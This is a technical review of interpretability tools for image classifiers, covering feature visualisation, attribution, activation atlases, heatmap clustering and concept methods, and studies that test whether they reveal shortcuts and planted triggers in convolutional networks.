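In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Chris Olah and colleagues combined feature visualisation with attribution in interactive diagrams of GoogLeNet. They took the activations at one position in a photograph, such as the ear of a Labrador, sorted them by size and paired each one with a feature visualisation of its channel. In this "semantic dictionary", a developer sees a floppy ear, a dog's snout and some fur instead of a list of channel numbers. The team preferred pictures to words because words lose detail. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors that differ in the ear's length, droop and surroundings, and the label "floppy ear" would not distinguish them.

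A strongly active channel may still have no effect on the output. In a bright photograph of a tagged horse, channel C of the toy network is 10 at every position, so it would come first in the semantic dictionary, ahead of the tag channel's 8. The team therefore also estimated each activation's contribution to a logit by multiplying the activation by the logit's gradient with respect to it. Summing the contributions over channels gives a heatmap, and summing them over positions gives one number per channel, called a channel attribution. For the tagged horse, the attributions are 1 for A, 4 for B and 0 for C, so sorting by attribution puts B's picture of text first.

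One of the diagrams explains why a photograph got one label instead of another. It keeps only the channels that contribute most to either class and shows their pictures. When the user points at a channel, it also shows where that channel was active. The diagrams also trace contributions between hidden layers, so clicking on a channel shows which earlier channels raised its activation. This simple form of attribution needed an adjustment for GoogLeNet because max pooling leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradients. To reduce the pattern, the team divided each gradient among the cells of a pooling window in proportion to their activations.

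A layer of GoogLeNet has hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of activations, far more than anyone wants to read. To shorten the list, the team merged channels that are active together by using non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which finds groups such that

activation of channel c at position p ≈ sum over groups of (strength of the group at p) × (weight of c in the group)

No strength or weight can be negative. Suppose the toy network had a fourth channel, D, that responds to manes and is always half as active as channel A. In the dark tagged photograph, A is 4 and D is 2 at the top left, while B is 8 at the bottom right. Two groups reproduce all 16 activations exactly. The first combines A and D with weights of 2 and 1 and has a strength of 2 at the top left. The second contains only B. The tool would then show two pictures, each with its own place in the photograph.

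Real activations don't divide this neatly, so using fewer groups shortens the list but increases the error. A tool can also factorise the contributions instead of the activations, so that the groups reflect what caused the label more than what the network detected. Either way, the tool has to compute new groups for each photograph.

Olah and colleagues had doubts about both ingredients. A semantic dictionary assumes that a channel means the same thing in every image and that its picture shows that meaning. They found many GoogLeNet channels for which this seemed true, but also polysemantic ones. They chose GoogLeNet partly because its channels seemed unusually meaningful, so the diagrams may work less well on other networks.

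They also noted evidence that many attribution methods are unreliable. For example, when regions duplicate evidence, how credit is divided depends on which region appears first. They considered attribution between neighbouring layers much safer, because those layers are related almost linearly.

Combining the methods can also combine their errors. Suppose a picture describes its channel correctly 90% of the time, and attribution identifies the right channel 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, both are right only 81% of the time, although the finished diagram looks more convincing than either part alone.

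### Activation atlases

A semantic dictionary covers one photograph at a time, but in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) used an embedding method to cover a million photographs from ImageNet. They ran each photograph through GoogLeNet and kept the list of activations at one random position. They used UMAP to arrange the lists in two dimensions, drew a grid over the map, averaged the activations in each cell, and made a picture to match each average. They labelled each cell with the class to which its activations contributed most. The resulting atlas has regions for animal heads, fur, water, text and so on.

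To make the pictures, the team needed a target that keeps several channels in proportion. The usual target for a direction v is the dot product h · v, where h is the list of activations that the picture produces. With v = (1, 2), the lists (0, 10) and (4, 8) both score 20, although only the second has the right proportions. The team used

score = (h · v) × (cosine of the angle between h and v)ⁿ

With n = 4, the lists score 12.8 and 20, so the search prefers the second.

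An atlas can also compare two classes by placing each picture according to which class it supports more. When the team compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one picture on the shark side looked like a baseball. The same combination of channels seemed to respond to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the top label changed to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball". An atlas comparing snorkellers with scuba divers suggested that GoogLeNet uses its steam locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks.

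The team then tested sets of ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the label to the intended class in about 2 of every 5 photographs, or about half with the best corner and size. The team also tested a patch of random noise, in case a patch worked merely by hiding part of the object. Methods designed to find harmful patches automatically are much more reliable, and the team says that many comparisons between classes reveal nothing of this kind. But here people made a guess from the pictures and then confirmed it on the network's output. They probably wouldn't have got the idea from the training data, since photographs of sharks rarely include baseballs.

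Any distortion in the map also distorts the atlas. If UMAP puts the activations (4, 0) and (0, 8) into the same cell, their average is (2, 4), and the picture shows a mixture of animal and text that neither photograph contained. Clustering the activations in the full space avoids this, but the team found the resulting pictures harder to interpret. The size of the grid cells also affects what the averages hide. A region can appear in a different place in every layer, and the team found it hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two slightly different networks. One atlas takes between several minutes and several hours to compute, although 100,000 activations were often enough.

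Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, tested whether experts can read an atlas. Their network, UNI, is a vision transformer for microscope images of tissue, so the results may not carry over to convolutional networks. Four pathologists looked at each picture in the atlas and named the tissue or cancer. The team measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

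κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For nine types of bowel tissue, κ was 0.75 for real images, 0.58 for atlas pictures and 0.31 for pictures that maximise a class logit. Atlas pictures may be easier to recognise than class pictures because they are optimised towards activations that real tissue produced, while class pictures are optimised to make the logit as high as possible.

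The pathologists agreed less about cancers:

| Cancers in the atlas | κ with adenocarcinomas from all organs merged | κ with every cancer separate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 types | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| 11 types | 0.37 | 0.11 |

The paper's summary contrasts 0.82 for coarse groups with 0.11 for subclasses, but those two values also come from different sets of cancers. For the 11 types, even the coarse groups gave 0.37. Some of the disagreement arises because tumours of the colon and rectum look alike in real images too.

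For the tissue atlas, the labels computed by attribution matched the pathologists' labels about as well as the pathologists' labels matched one another. This supports labelling cells automatically when the classes look distinct. It doesn't show that the network relies on the patterns the pathologists recognised, and Gustav and colleagues describe the pictures as exploratory summaries, not causal explanations.

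### Clustering heatmaps instead of images

A developer looking for shortcuts needs to know which photographs the network classifies for similar reasons. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) finds these groups by clustering heatmaps, a method called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). Clustering embeddings doesn't reveal them, because an embedding also contains everything the network detected but didn't use.

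SpRAy uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to make a heatmap for every photograph of a class, then shrinks all the heatmaps to one small size. It links photographs with similar heatmaps and looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. To find the number of groups, it computes the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links. If the photographs form k completely separate groups, k of the eigenvalues are 0. In real data, these eigenvalues are only close to 0, so SpRAy looks for a large jump, called an eigengap, between one eigenvalue and the next. A person then inspects the groups. SpRAy's developers also drew t-SNE maps of the heatmaps, but the grouping doesn't depend on them.

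They applied SpRAy to two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs in 20 classes. One was a neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises the statistics of small image patches and isn't a neural network. Both had high accuracy. For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four strategies for recognising a horse:

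- the horse and its rider
- a source tag in an upright photograph
- wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding
- a source tag in a wide photograph

About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which gave the source of the image. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, and its decision hardly changed when the tag was missing.

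The neural network had a different fault, which involved padding. It accepted only square images, so the team had padded any photographs that weren't square. The padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue because the photographs showed sky. SpRAy found a cluster of aeroplane photographs whose heatmaps highlighted the padding, and changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

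The padding result is better evidence for SpRAy than the tag result. The team had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing the padding. They already knew about the tag from individual heatmaps, so finding it again showed only that the method can recover a known fault.

Two of the four horse strategies involve the same tag. They probably form separate clusters because shrinking tall and wide heatmaps to the standard size puts the tag in different places. A cue that can appear anywhere in an image might scatter over many small clusters or form none, and Delzer and Bender had mixed results when they used SpRAy to replace manual labels. Clustering channel attributions avoids this problem, since a text channel makes the same contribution wherever the tag is. But it requires a network with channels, which the Fisher vector classifier doesn't have.

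Larger collections produce too many clusters for a person to inspect. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy to ImageNet. Their version ranks the 1,000 classes by how cleanly a straight boundary can separate their clusters, so a person can start with the classes most likely to contain a distinct strategy. They argue that the alternatives are reading thousands of heatmaps one by one or testing for concepts somebody already suspects.

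### From channels to named concepts

SpRAy shows which photographs the network classifies using the same strategy, but a person still has to work out what the highlighted regions have in common. Several newer methods split a single prediction into contributions from different concepts and show examples of each concept.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) introduced concept relevance propagation in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. Like LRP, it starts by passing the logit backwards. At a chosen layer, it keeps one channel's share of the logit, sets the other channels' shares to 0 and continues to the pixels. In the toy network, the tagged horse's logit of 5 divides into 1 for channel A and 4 for channel B. Keeping only channel A gives a heatmap of the animal, and keeping only channel B gives one of the tag.

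For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap highlighted mainly the head. Separate heatmaps for individual channels showed that one responded to a red spot on the head, another to the black eye, and two more to the dots on the body. The dots contributed most. The team chose these descriptions by looking at example photographs for each channel.

They also changed how to choose those examples. They take the photographs in which the channel contributes most to a given class, rather than those that activate it most. The two sets can differ completely. In the toy network, the brightest photographs activate channel C most, but it contributes nothing in any photograph. The choice also depends on the class, so a channel for black eyes can have one set of examples for woodpeckers and another for cats.

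The method depends on LRP, which needs suitable rules for every layer. Achtibat and colleagues write that the method applies to almost any model, but a group that includes several of them wrote in 2025 that it was not yet available for vision transformers. A tool can get a similar division on more architectures by multiplying activations by gradients, as in Olah's diagrams.

Single channels may also be the wrong units, since a channel can respond to several things. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) used NMF to find combinations of channels, as Olah's team had, but across many photographs. The method takes all the photographs that the network gives a certain label, including those it mislabels, and cuts them into crops. It averages each crop's activations over positions and factorises the results. The resulting combinations, or concepts, are the same for every crop, so a developer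 can compare photographs. The crops with the most of a concept serve as its examples. For chainsaws, the concepts seemed to be the engine, the blade, a person's head, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks.

Deep layers can blend several concepts into one. If a concept's examples make no sense, the method takes the 10% of crops in which that concept is strongest and factorises their activations from an earlier layer, which may separate the blended concepts.

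To measure how much each concept matters, the method randomly turns the concepts up and down and records the logit. A concept's total Sobol index is

index = average variance that remains when all other concepts are fixed ÷ total variance

For the tagged horse, suppose that one random factor between 0 and 1 multiplies the animal's contribution and another multiplies the tag's. The logit is then 1 × (animal factor) + 4 × (tag factor). Variance grows with the square of the contribution, so the tag's Sobol index is 16 ÷ 17 ≈ 0.94 and the animal's is about 0.06. The tag supplied only 80% of the logit, so a tool shouldn't present a Sobol index as a share of the logit. The index's advantages are that it doesn't depend on noisy gradients and that it includes the effects of concepts acting together.

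The method can then draw a heatmap for each concept. In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel", and an ordinary heatmap didn't show why. The two most important concepts seemed to be dirt, which appears in many photographs of shovels, and ski trousers, which people often wear when they clear snow. The astronaut's legs had apparently matched the ski trousers concept.

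In a test of usefulness, people studied a few photographs with the network's answers and explanations, then tried to predict its answers on new photographs. Fel and colleagues' method helped them significantly in two of three scenarios. The method requires activations that are never negative, as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also states. Any layer that ends in a ReLU meets this condition, but many recent networks use activation functions whose outputs can be slightly negative.

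These methods still require someone to look at the examples and name each concept, which isn't practical for thousands of channels. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, passed this work to CLIP, a model trained on images and captions that gives similar embeddings to images and texts with similar meanings. Their tool, SemanticLens, finds the photographs that activate a channel most, crops them to the relevant part and averages their CLIP embeddings. It then compares the average with a piece of text:

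match = similarity of the channel to the text − similarity of the channel to an empty text

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. A developer can type "watermark" and get the channels that respond to text printed over a photograph. Fraunhofer HHI, the research institute behind the tool, runs a public demonstration of this search.

A text search finds only the concepts that someone thinks to search for. Dreyer and colleagues instead listed valid concepts for a class and looked for important channels that matched none of them. For "ox" in a ResNet-50, the unmatched channels responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which are common in the training photographs of oxen. They checked 26 ImageNet classes this way and found that the network relied partly on background or other unwanted concepts in every one. Snow mattered for "shovel", which is consistent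 with the ski trousers in the astronaut example, although the two teams used different methods and different versions of ResNet-50.

A network can rely partly on a cue without the cue deciding the label. The team generated images that contained an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart but no ox. For each cue, a real photograph of an ox had a higher "ox" logit than a generated image more than 98% of the time. With all three cues in one image, this fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the network's top five labels for over half of those images. The cues clearly raise the logit, but much less decisively than the tag does in the toy network.

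SemanticLens also found faults in a network that detects melanoma, a type of skin cancer. Some channels responded to red skin, plasters and rulers. The network treated red skin and plasters as strong evidence against melanoma, and rulers as slight evidence for it. Removing 40 of the 512 channels in one layer had little effect on the network's reliance on these cues. Accuracy on harmless cases still fell by over 20% when the team reddened the skin in test images. The network must therefore have had other routes for the same information, so a list of suspicious channels shouldn't be treated as a complete account of where a shortcut is. Retraining worked much better. The team removed the affected photographs and randomly added artificial plasters, rulers and similar marks to the others.

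The labels depend on CLIP as well as on the network under study. Zebra stripes and fish stripes may have similar representations in CLIP but play different roles in a network that has to tell the two animals apart. The medical study needed a version of CLIP trained on skin images, and equivalent versions may not exist for other specialised subjects.

In *Why Does It Look There?*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) follow the network's own training instead of using a second model. They cluster the activation lists from all positions into 32 patterns and use Grad-CAM to measure how much the network relies on each pattern at successive points in training. They then use regression to relate changes in this reliance to changes in confidence. On handwritten digits, a ResNet-50 learned early to separate 7 from 2 and 6, and only later from 1 and 9, which share more strokes with 7. One pattern counted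 as evidence for 7 at some points in training and for 2 at others.

The team altered training images that contained such uncertain patterns and trained the network a little more. The network then confused the two most easily confused classes on about 5 fewer images for the digits and 23 fewer for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. These are modest gains on easy datasets. A regression also can't show that a pattern caused the change in confidence. The method is attractive for a general tool because it needs only Grad-CAM, clustering and some saved copies of the network.

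### Finding the tag in the toy network

Channel attributions for the four horse photographs leave out the brightness that dominated their embeddings.

| Photograph | Embedding (A, B, C) | Channel attribution (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged, dark | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 4, 0) |
| Tagged, bright | (1, 2, 10) | (1, 4, 0) |
| Untagged, dark | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
| Untagged, bright | (4, 0, 10) | (4, 0, 0) |

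The two tagged photographs now coincide, and so do the two untagged ones. The distance between the pairs is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the tool links only photographs with the same attributions, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two clusters.

The cluster of tagged horses has its largest attribution in channel B. The channel's picture shows text, and the heatmaps of the photographs in the cluster highlight the corner with the tag. A developer who had never thought about tags would now have reason to test whether the network uses them to recognize horses. The test suggested earlier for channel B was to paste the tag onto a photograph of a car. Doing this raises the horse logit to 4 and changes the label to "horse", as it did for the Ferrari.

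The final test is necessary because a separate cluster isn't always a fault. A network might reasonably recognise some horses by their heads and others by their legs, which would also produce two clusters. A shortcut can also exist without forming its own cluster. If every horse photograph had a tag, all the attributions would be (1, 4, 0) and would form a single cluster. The tool should therefore show the most important channels for the whole class as well as for each cluster.

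### What a combined tool has to share

For this sequence to work, all the methods must refer to the same units. If the embedding uses activations from before a ReLU and the attribution uses activations from after it, "channel 187" means two slightly different things. A tool can avoid this by computing the embeddings, channel attributions and heatmaps from the same reading of one layer:

```
build_index(images, layer):
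    for each image:
        A = read(image, layer)
        G = gradient(image, predicted class, layer)
        save the mean of A over positions       (embedding)
        save the sum of G × A over positions    (channel attribution)
        save the sum of G × A over channels     (small heatmap)

explain_class(class):
    cluster the channel attributions of images with this label
    for the whole class and for each cluster:
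        find the channels with the largest average attribution
        fetch their pictures, or make them if they don't exist
        show them beside typical photographs and heatmaps
```

Combinations of channels, found by NMF or a sparse autoencoder, can replace single channels if every method accepts them. The combinations have to be the same for all photographs, as in CRAFT, because groups fitted to a single photograph, like those in Olah's diagrams, can't serve as coordinates for clustering.

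For a layer with 512 channels and a 7×7 grid, the tool needs to save 1,073 numbers per photograph, or about 43 megabytes for 10,000 photographs. Making pictures takes much more computation. At 2,560 steps per picture, making a picture for each of the 512 channels would take 1.3 million forward and backward passes, so the tool should make them only for channels that turn out to matter, and then save them.

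CoRelAy, a companion to Zennit developed by Anders and colleagues, shows how to reuse such results. It builds an analysis such as SpRAy from separate steps and stores each step's result under a code computed from that step's input and settings. If a user changes only the number of clusters, CoRelAy loads the stored results of the earlier steps instead of repeating them. In a general tool, the code should also depend on the network's weights and the image preprocessing. Otherwise, a developer who retrains the network might see new heatmaps beside pictures made from the old version.

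ViRelAy, the other companion, displays the results in a web browser. It links the original images, their heatmaps, a two-dimensional map of the heatmaps, the cluster labels and any overall scores. A user can explore a group of points on the map alongside the matching images and heatmaps, then bookmark the finding or share it with a colleague. These links also help users catch a misleading map, because they can see at once whether the images in an apparent cluster have similar heatmaps. Adding channel pictures to the same display would help the developer guess what the highlighted regions have in common.

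The display also needs a limit, so that the developer doesn't have to look through channels that hardly matter. Showing the five or ten largest contributions is a reasonable start, provided the tool also reports how much it has left out. Measuring contributions as shares of the logit can be misleading when some are negative. If one channel contributes 6 and another −2, the logit is 4 and the first channel appears to supply 150% of it. Dividing by the sum of the absolute contributions instead gives 6 ÷ 8 = 75%. For the tagged horse, channel B alone accounts for 80% by this measure, so one picture is nearly enough. If the ten largest contributions in another network account for only 30%, the developer should look at the rest of the list before deciding what the network relies on.

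## Does such a tool find faults that accuracy misses?

If a tool reveals nothing suspicious about a network, a developer can't tell whether the network is sound or the tool has missed a fault. To test the tool, researchers build a network with a known fault, such as a reliance on text tags, show the tool's output to people or programs that don't know about the fault, and count how often they identify it. They also need to include sound networks, to count false alarms.

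Suppose a tool flags 8 out of 10 faulty networks and 4 out of 10 sound ones. If one network in ten is faulty, the tool flags 8 faulty networks and 36 sound ones out of every 100, so only 18% of its warnings are correct. The form of the question also affects how often people are right by luck. Someone who picks a fault from a list of eight has a 12.5% chance of guessing correctly, while someone who has to describe the fault without a list will almost never guess it.

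### Shortcuts that the user doesn't suspect

Many demonstrations of these methods involve a shortcut that the researchers already knew about, like the tag on the horse photographs. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations also help a user who doesn't already suspect a shortcut (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They trained small convolutional networks and ResNet-50s on X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. For the faulty networks, they added a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

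To confirm the fault, they added the cue to images the network had assigned to other classes. They called a network faulty if it reassigned more than 85% of these images to the cue's class, and sound if it reassigned fewer than 10% with each of the three cues. They then compared the networks' heatmaps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using the structural similarity index, which equals 1 for identical images.

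| Method | Bone age, faulty network | Bone age, sound network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag in the faulty networks, but they also highlighted it in networks that ignored it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better in the sound network than in the faulty one. A bright patch over the tag would have given a user little reason to prefer one network to the other. The index has the weaknesses that Binder's team described, but they seem unlikely to explain a false alarm of this size. None of the methods reliably revealed when a network relied on the blurred background, even in images that contained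 that background.

The team also compared heatmaps of faulty and sound networks on images without the tag. A user would have only such images if the test set lacked the cue. For three of the methods, similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a user couldn't detect an unknown cue from the heatmaps. But on the scale they use, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the heatmaps did differ. The better reason for their conclusion is that a user normally has only one network and doesn't know what a sound network's heatmaps would look like.

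A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, tested this more directly. They looked at a network that identifies dog breeds and rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. Each participant saw one of three kinds of explanation or, in the control group, only the network's predictions. The explanations were SmoothGrad, TCAV and the training images that most influenced a prediction. TCAV takes a concept that the user has named, such as stripes, finds its direction in a layer's activations and measures how sensitive the class logit is to that direction.

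| What participants saw | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The numbers are median ratings. People who saw only predictions rated the faulty network as highly as the sound one, so predictions alone did not help them detect the fault. SmoothGrad and TCAV helped by lowering the faulty network's rating one point to 3, but that is still a neutral rating. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty network.

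The control group did a weak version of an output test, because they looked at predictions without changing the images. Pasting the tag onto new images separates the two networks almost perfectly, since the researchers had used that same test to classify them as faulty or sound. But like TCAV, this test requires the developer to suspect a particular cue beforehand. For a developer who does, Adebayo and colleagues recommend making heatmaps for images that contain the cue and for the class it is thought to predict.

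Their negative result may not apply to every method. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score how well any type of explanation detects shortcuts that the user doesn't know about. According to its subtitle, some explanations "may be effective".

### Locating and naming a planted trigger

The shortcuts in that study affected images that a developer might have, but some faults appear only when an image contains something that the test set doesn't. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve faults of this kind in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each fault links a trigger to an unrelated label, so the network may assign the label "cicada" to any photograph that contains a fork. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face; four were visual styles, such as an image redrawn with the texture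 of jelly beans; and four were ordinary objects. The network's accuracy on normal images fell by 2.9 percentage points, but a developer couldn't infer from that drop that the network had a fault, or what the fault was.

The team started with attribution and made the task easy by using images that already contained a patch. They ran 16 methods from Captum on 100 images, for both the ResNet-50 and an older network, VGG-19. They then computed the correlation between each heatmap and the true position of the patch. For comparison, they did the same with an edge detector, which does not use the network at all.

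Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including the plain gradient and LIME, were modestly better than it on average. The remaining ten, including integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, were not better on average.

This measure favours some methods over others. A heatmap scores higher for covering the whole patch evenly, but a network might recognise a smiley face by its eyes and mouth alone, and a heatmap that correctly highlighted only those would score badly. Occlusion covers square regions, which suits a square patch. The 16 methods also included a hybrid of Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, but not ordinary Grad-CAM. Still, a developer who picks an attribution method from a popular library and keeps its default settings has a good chance of getting one that locates this kind of fault no better than an edge detector.

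Feature synthesis methods, which construct images that produce a chosen output, don't need any images with the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested nine. Some were the feature visualisation methods described earlier. Others were designed to find a patch that makes the network give a particular label to any photograph it appears on, and the most successful of these used an image generator to keep the patch recognisable. For each fault, 900 participants, 100 per method, saw ten pictures from one method, and another 100 saw the pictures from all nine. They then chose the trigger from eight options.

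With the best single method, people chose the right answer 49% of the time, about four times the rate for guessing. Feature visualisation with the Fourier method gave no convincing sign of success. Pictures of the ten hidden channels most strongly linked to the faulty class did worse than pictures of the class logit, partly because many of those channels had nothing to do with the trigger. A tool that follows the procedure in the previous section would show such channels too, so it should show the logit's picture beside them. People who saw the pictures from all nine methods did best, though their lead was not statistically significant. No method helped people recognise the styles.

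The synthesis methods therefore did more with less information, as Casper and colleagues put it, but the two experiments can't be compared directly because one measured overlap with a patch and the other measured human answers. The participants also had help that a developer wouldn't have, since every picture was for a class that the researchers knew to be faulty and the right answer was always on the list. A developer would have to look through pictures for all 1,000 classes with no list of answers.

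### A competition with four secret faults

The same network had four more faults that the paper did not disclose. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) invited other researchers to name them and to beat the 49% record, and report the results in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. One team set a new record by refining the generator method. Styles remained very hard to recognise.

The four secret triggers were ordinary objects (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), and they were fairly weak, changing the label in only 18% to 40% of the images that contained them. Two of the five entries had all four correct, two had three, and one had only the spoon. This result is more impressive than the survey scores because the entrants had no list of options to choose from, although they were experts with time to experiment and the survey used ordinary participants.

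Both entries that named all four used a clean copy of the network. In one, TextCAVs, Angus Nicolson trained a simple layer to convert CLIP's embedding of a word into a direction in the faulty network's activations. This let him measure how sensitive a class logit was to any word without collecting example images. From a long list of words, he kept those to which the faulty network was much more sensitive than a normal ImageNet network. The other entry compared which classes the two networks confused.

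A clean copy makes the search much easier because comparing the network with it rules out everything the network has legitimately learned. A team that has retrained a public model can use the original for this, but a team whose own data contain a shortcut has no clean copy, because every network they train on those data is likely to learn the shortcut.

Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs entered a version of the company's prototype method and named three of the four. When they maximised a class logit, the stronger, natural features of the class tended to hide the trigger. Changing what they maximised helped, but the natural features still dominated many of the pictures. They concluded that the method might be hard to use to find such faults at scale. A shortcut that contributes only a little to a logit could stay hidden in the same way.

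### Nine networks with known shortcuts

Delzer and Bender's reproducibility study is closer to the conditions developers face in medicine, where images are scarce and the shortcut comes from the data. They used five two-class datasets.

| Dataset | What the network should recognise | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Whether a celebrity is smiling | How opaque a watermark is |
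| Blond | Whether a celebrity is blond | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer in microscope images of tissue | Colour cast that differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Growth stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

They made two versions of each dataset except Follicles, which had too few images to resample, so they used it unchanged, with its naturally occurring shortcut. In the symmetric version, the cue agreed with the label in 98% of the images in each class. In the asymmetric version, half the images in one class had the cue, and 98% of the images in the other class lacked it. With 800 training images and 200 validation images, each rare combination of cue and label had 8 images for training and 2 for validation.

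They trained a ResNet-18 on each version and measured ordinary accuracy on validation images with the same shortcut. For worst-group accuracy, they divided the test images into four groups by label and cue and took the lowest score. They then used SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps, to try to recover the groups without using information about which images contained the cue. The last column below gives the share of images that SpRAy assigned to a rare group and that had the right cue.

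| Version | Ordinary accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | SpRAy's rare groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 97.5% | 1.8% | 100% and 82% correct |
| Squares, asymmetric | 92.0% | 12.0% | 100% correct |
| Smiling, symmetric | 94.0% | 7.3% | 20% and 58% correct |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 77.5% | 1.0% | No usable labels |
| Blond, symmetric | 92.0% | 38.2% | No usable labels |
| Blond, asymmetric | 89.0% | 40.6% | No usable labels |
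| Camelyon17, symmetric | 99.0% | 9.2% | 73% correct in one class, no usable labels in the other |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 88.5% | 42.1% | 82% correct |
| Follicles | 89.3% | 48.1% | 76% and 63% correct |

The cancer network that scored 99.0% was wrong nine times out of ten on the group it handled worst. A developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would have missed this.

SpRAy worked well only on the squares. In the symmetric version of Smiling, it assigned 30 images to a rare group that had 10, and only 6 of the 30 belonged there. This was partly because every photograph had a watermark and only its opacity varied, whereas in the original work on SpRAy a tag was either present or absent. Gender is harder still because a network can infer it from many features, such as hair, make-up and the shape of the chin, so the heatmaps for one gender needn't look alike. A rare group of ten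 images or fewer may also have no common pattern for a clustering method to find.

Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender had to draw t-SNE and UMAP maps with many settings and outline the clusters by hand in ViRelAy. The choice of layer mattered most. An intermediate layer was best for the squares, and one of the last layers was best for the other datasets. Attractive heatmaps didn't reliably lead to good clusters. Delzer and Bender made these choices knowing what the shortcut was, and doubt that someone without that knowledge could have got the same results.

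Some of SpRAy's apparent failures may have been discoveries of real shortcuts that nobody had planted. On Camelyon17, it grouped several images with a black bar across them, which by chance appeared in only one class. On Blond, it grouped photographs by background colour. The test counts both groupings as errors because it accepts only the planted shortcut as correct. Delzer and Bender had no labels for these cues and didn't follow them up.

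### Does finding the fault help to fix it?

They then compared five ways of correcting the networks. Two of them, deep feature reweighting and group DRO, don't use explanations. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, and group DRO retrains the whole network with extra weight on the groups it handles badly. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC find the direction in a layer's activations that represents the cue. P-ClArC removes the component along that direction from the activations, and RR-ClArC retrains the network to make its output less sensitive to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates altered images that change the network's answer and asks a teacher whether the true label has changed. If it hasn't, the network must have been relying on something that doesn't determine the label, and CFKD adds the image to the training set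 with its original label.

The table shows average accuracy over the four groups. The first column of results uses the true group labels and covers all nine versions. The other columns cover the five versions for which SpRAy produced labels for both classes.

| Correction | Uses explanations | Nine versions, true labels | Five versions, true labels | Five versions, SpRAy's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
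| None | – | 64.7% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Deep feature reweighting | No | 68.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | No | 71.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | Yes | 75.2% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | Yes | 78.9% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD | Yes | 84.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% (needs no group labels) |

Explanation-based methods came first on eight of the nine versions. The exception was the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, where deep feature reweighting was best and neither RR-ClArC nor CFKD improved the network.

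CFKD's lead should be discounted somewhat. Bender was the method's lead developer, and its teacher was a network trained on data without the shortcut, standing in for a human expert. The other methods had no such help. Deep feature reweighting was also at a disadvantage, because its developers recommend using fresh images and it had to reuse the training set. On most versions that meant 32 images, nearly all of which the network already classified correctly, which left almost nothing to learn from. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC had neither a teacher nor extra data, so their advantage over group DRO is better evidence that explanations help. But their settings came from a much larger search, and with two validation images in each rare group, the choice of settings depended heavily on luck.

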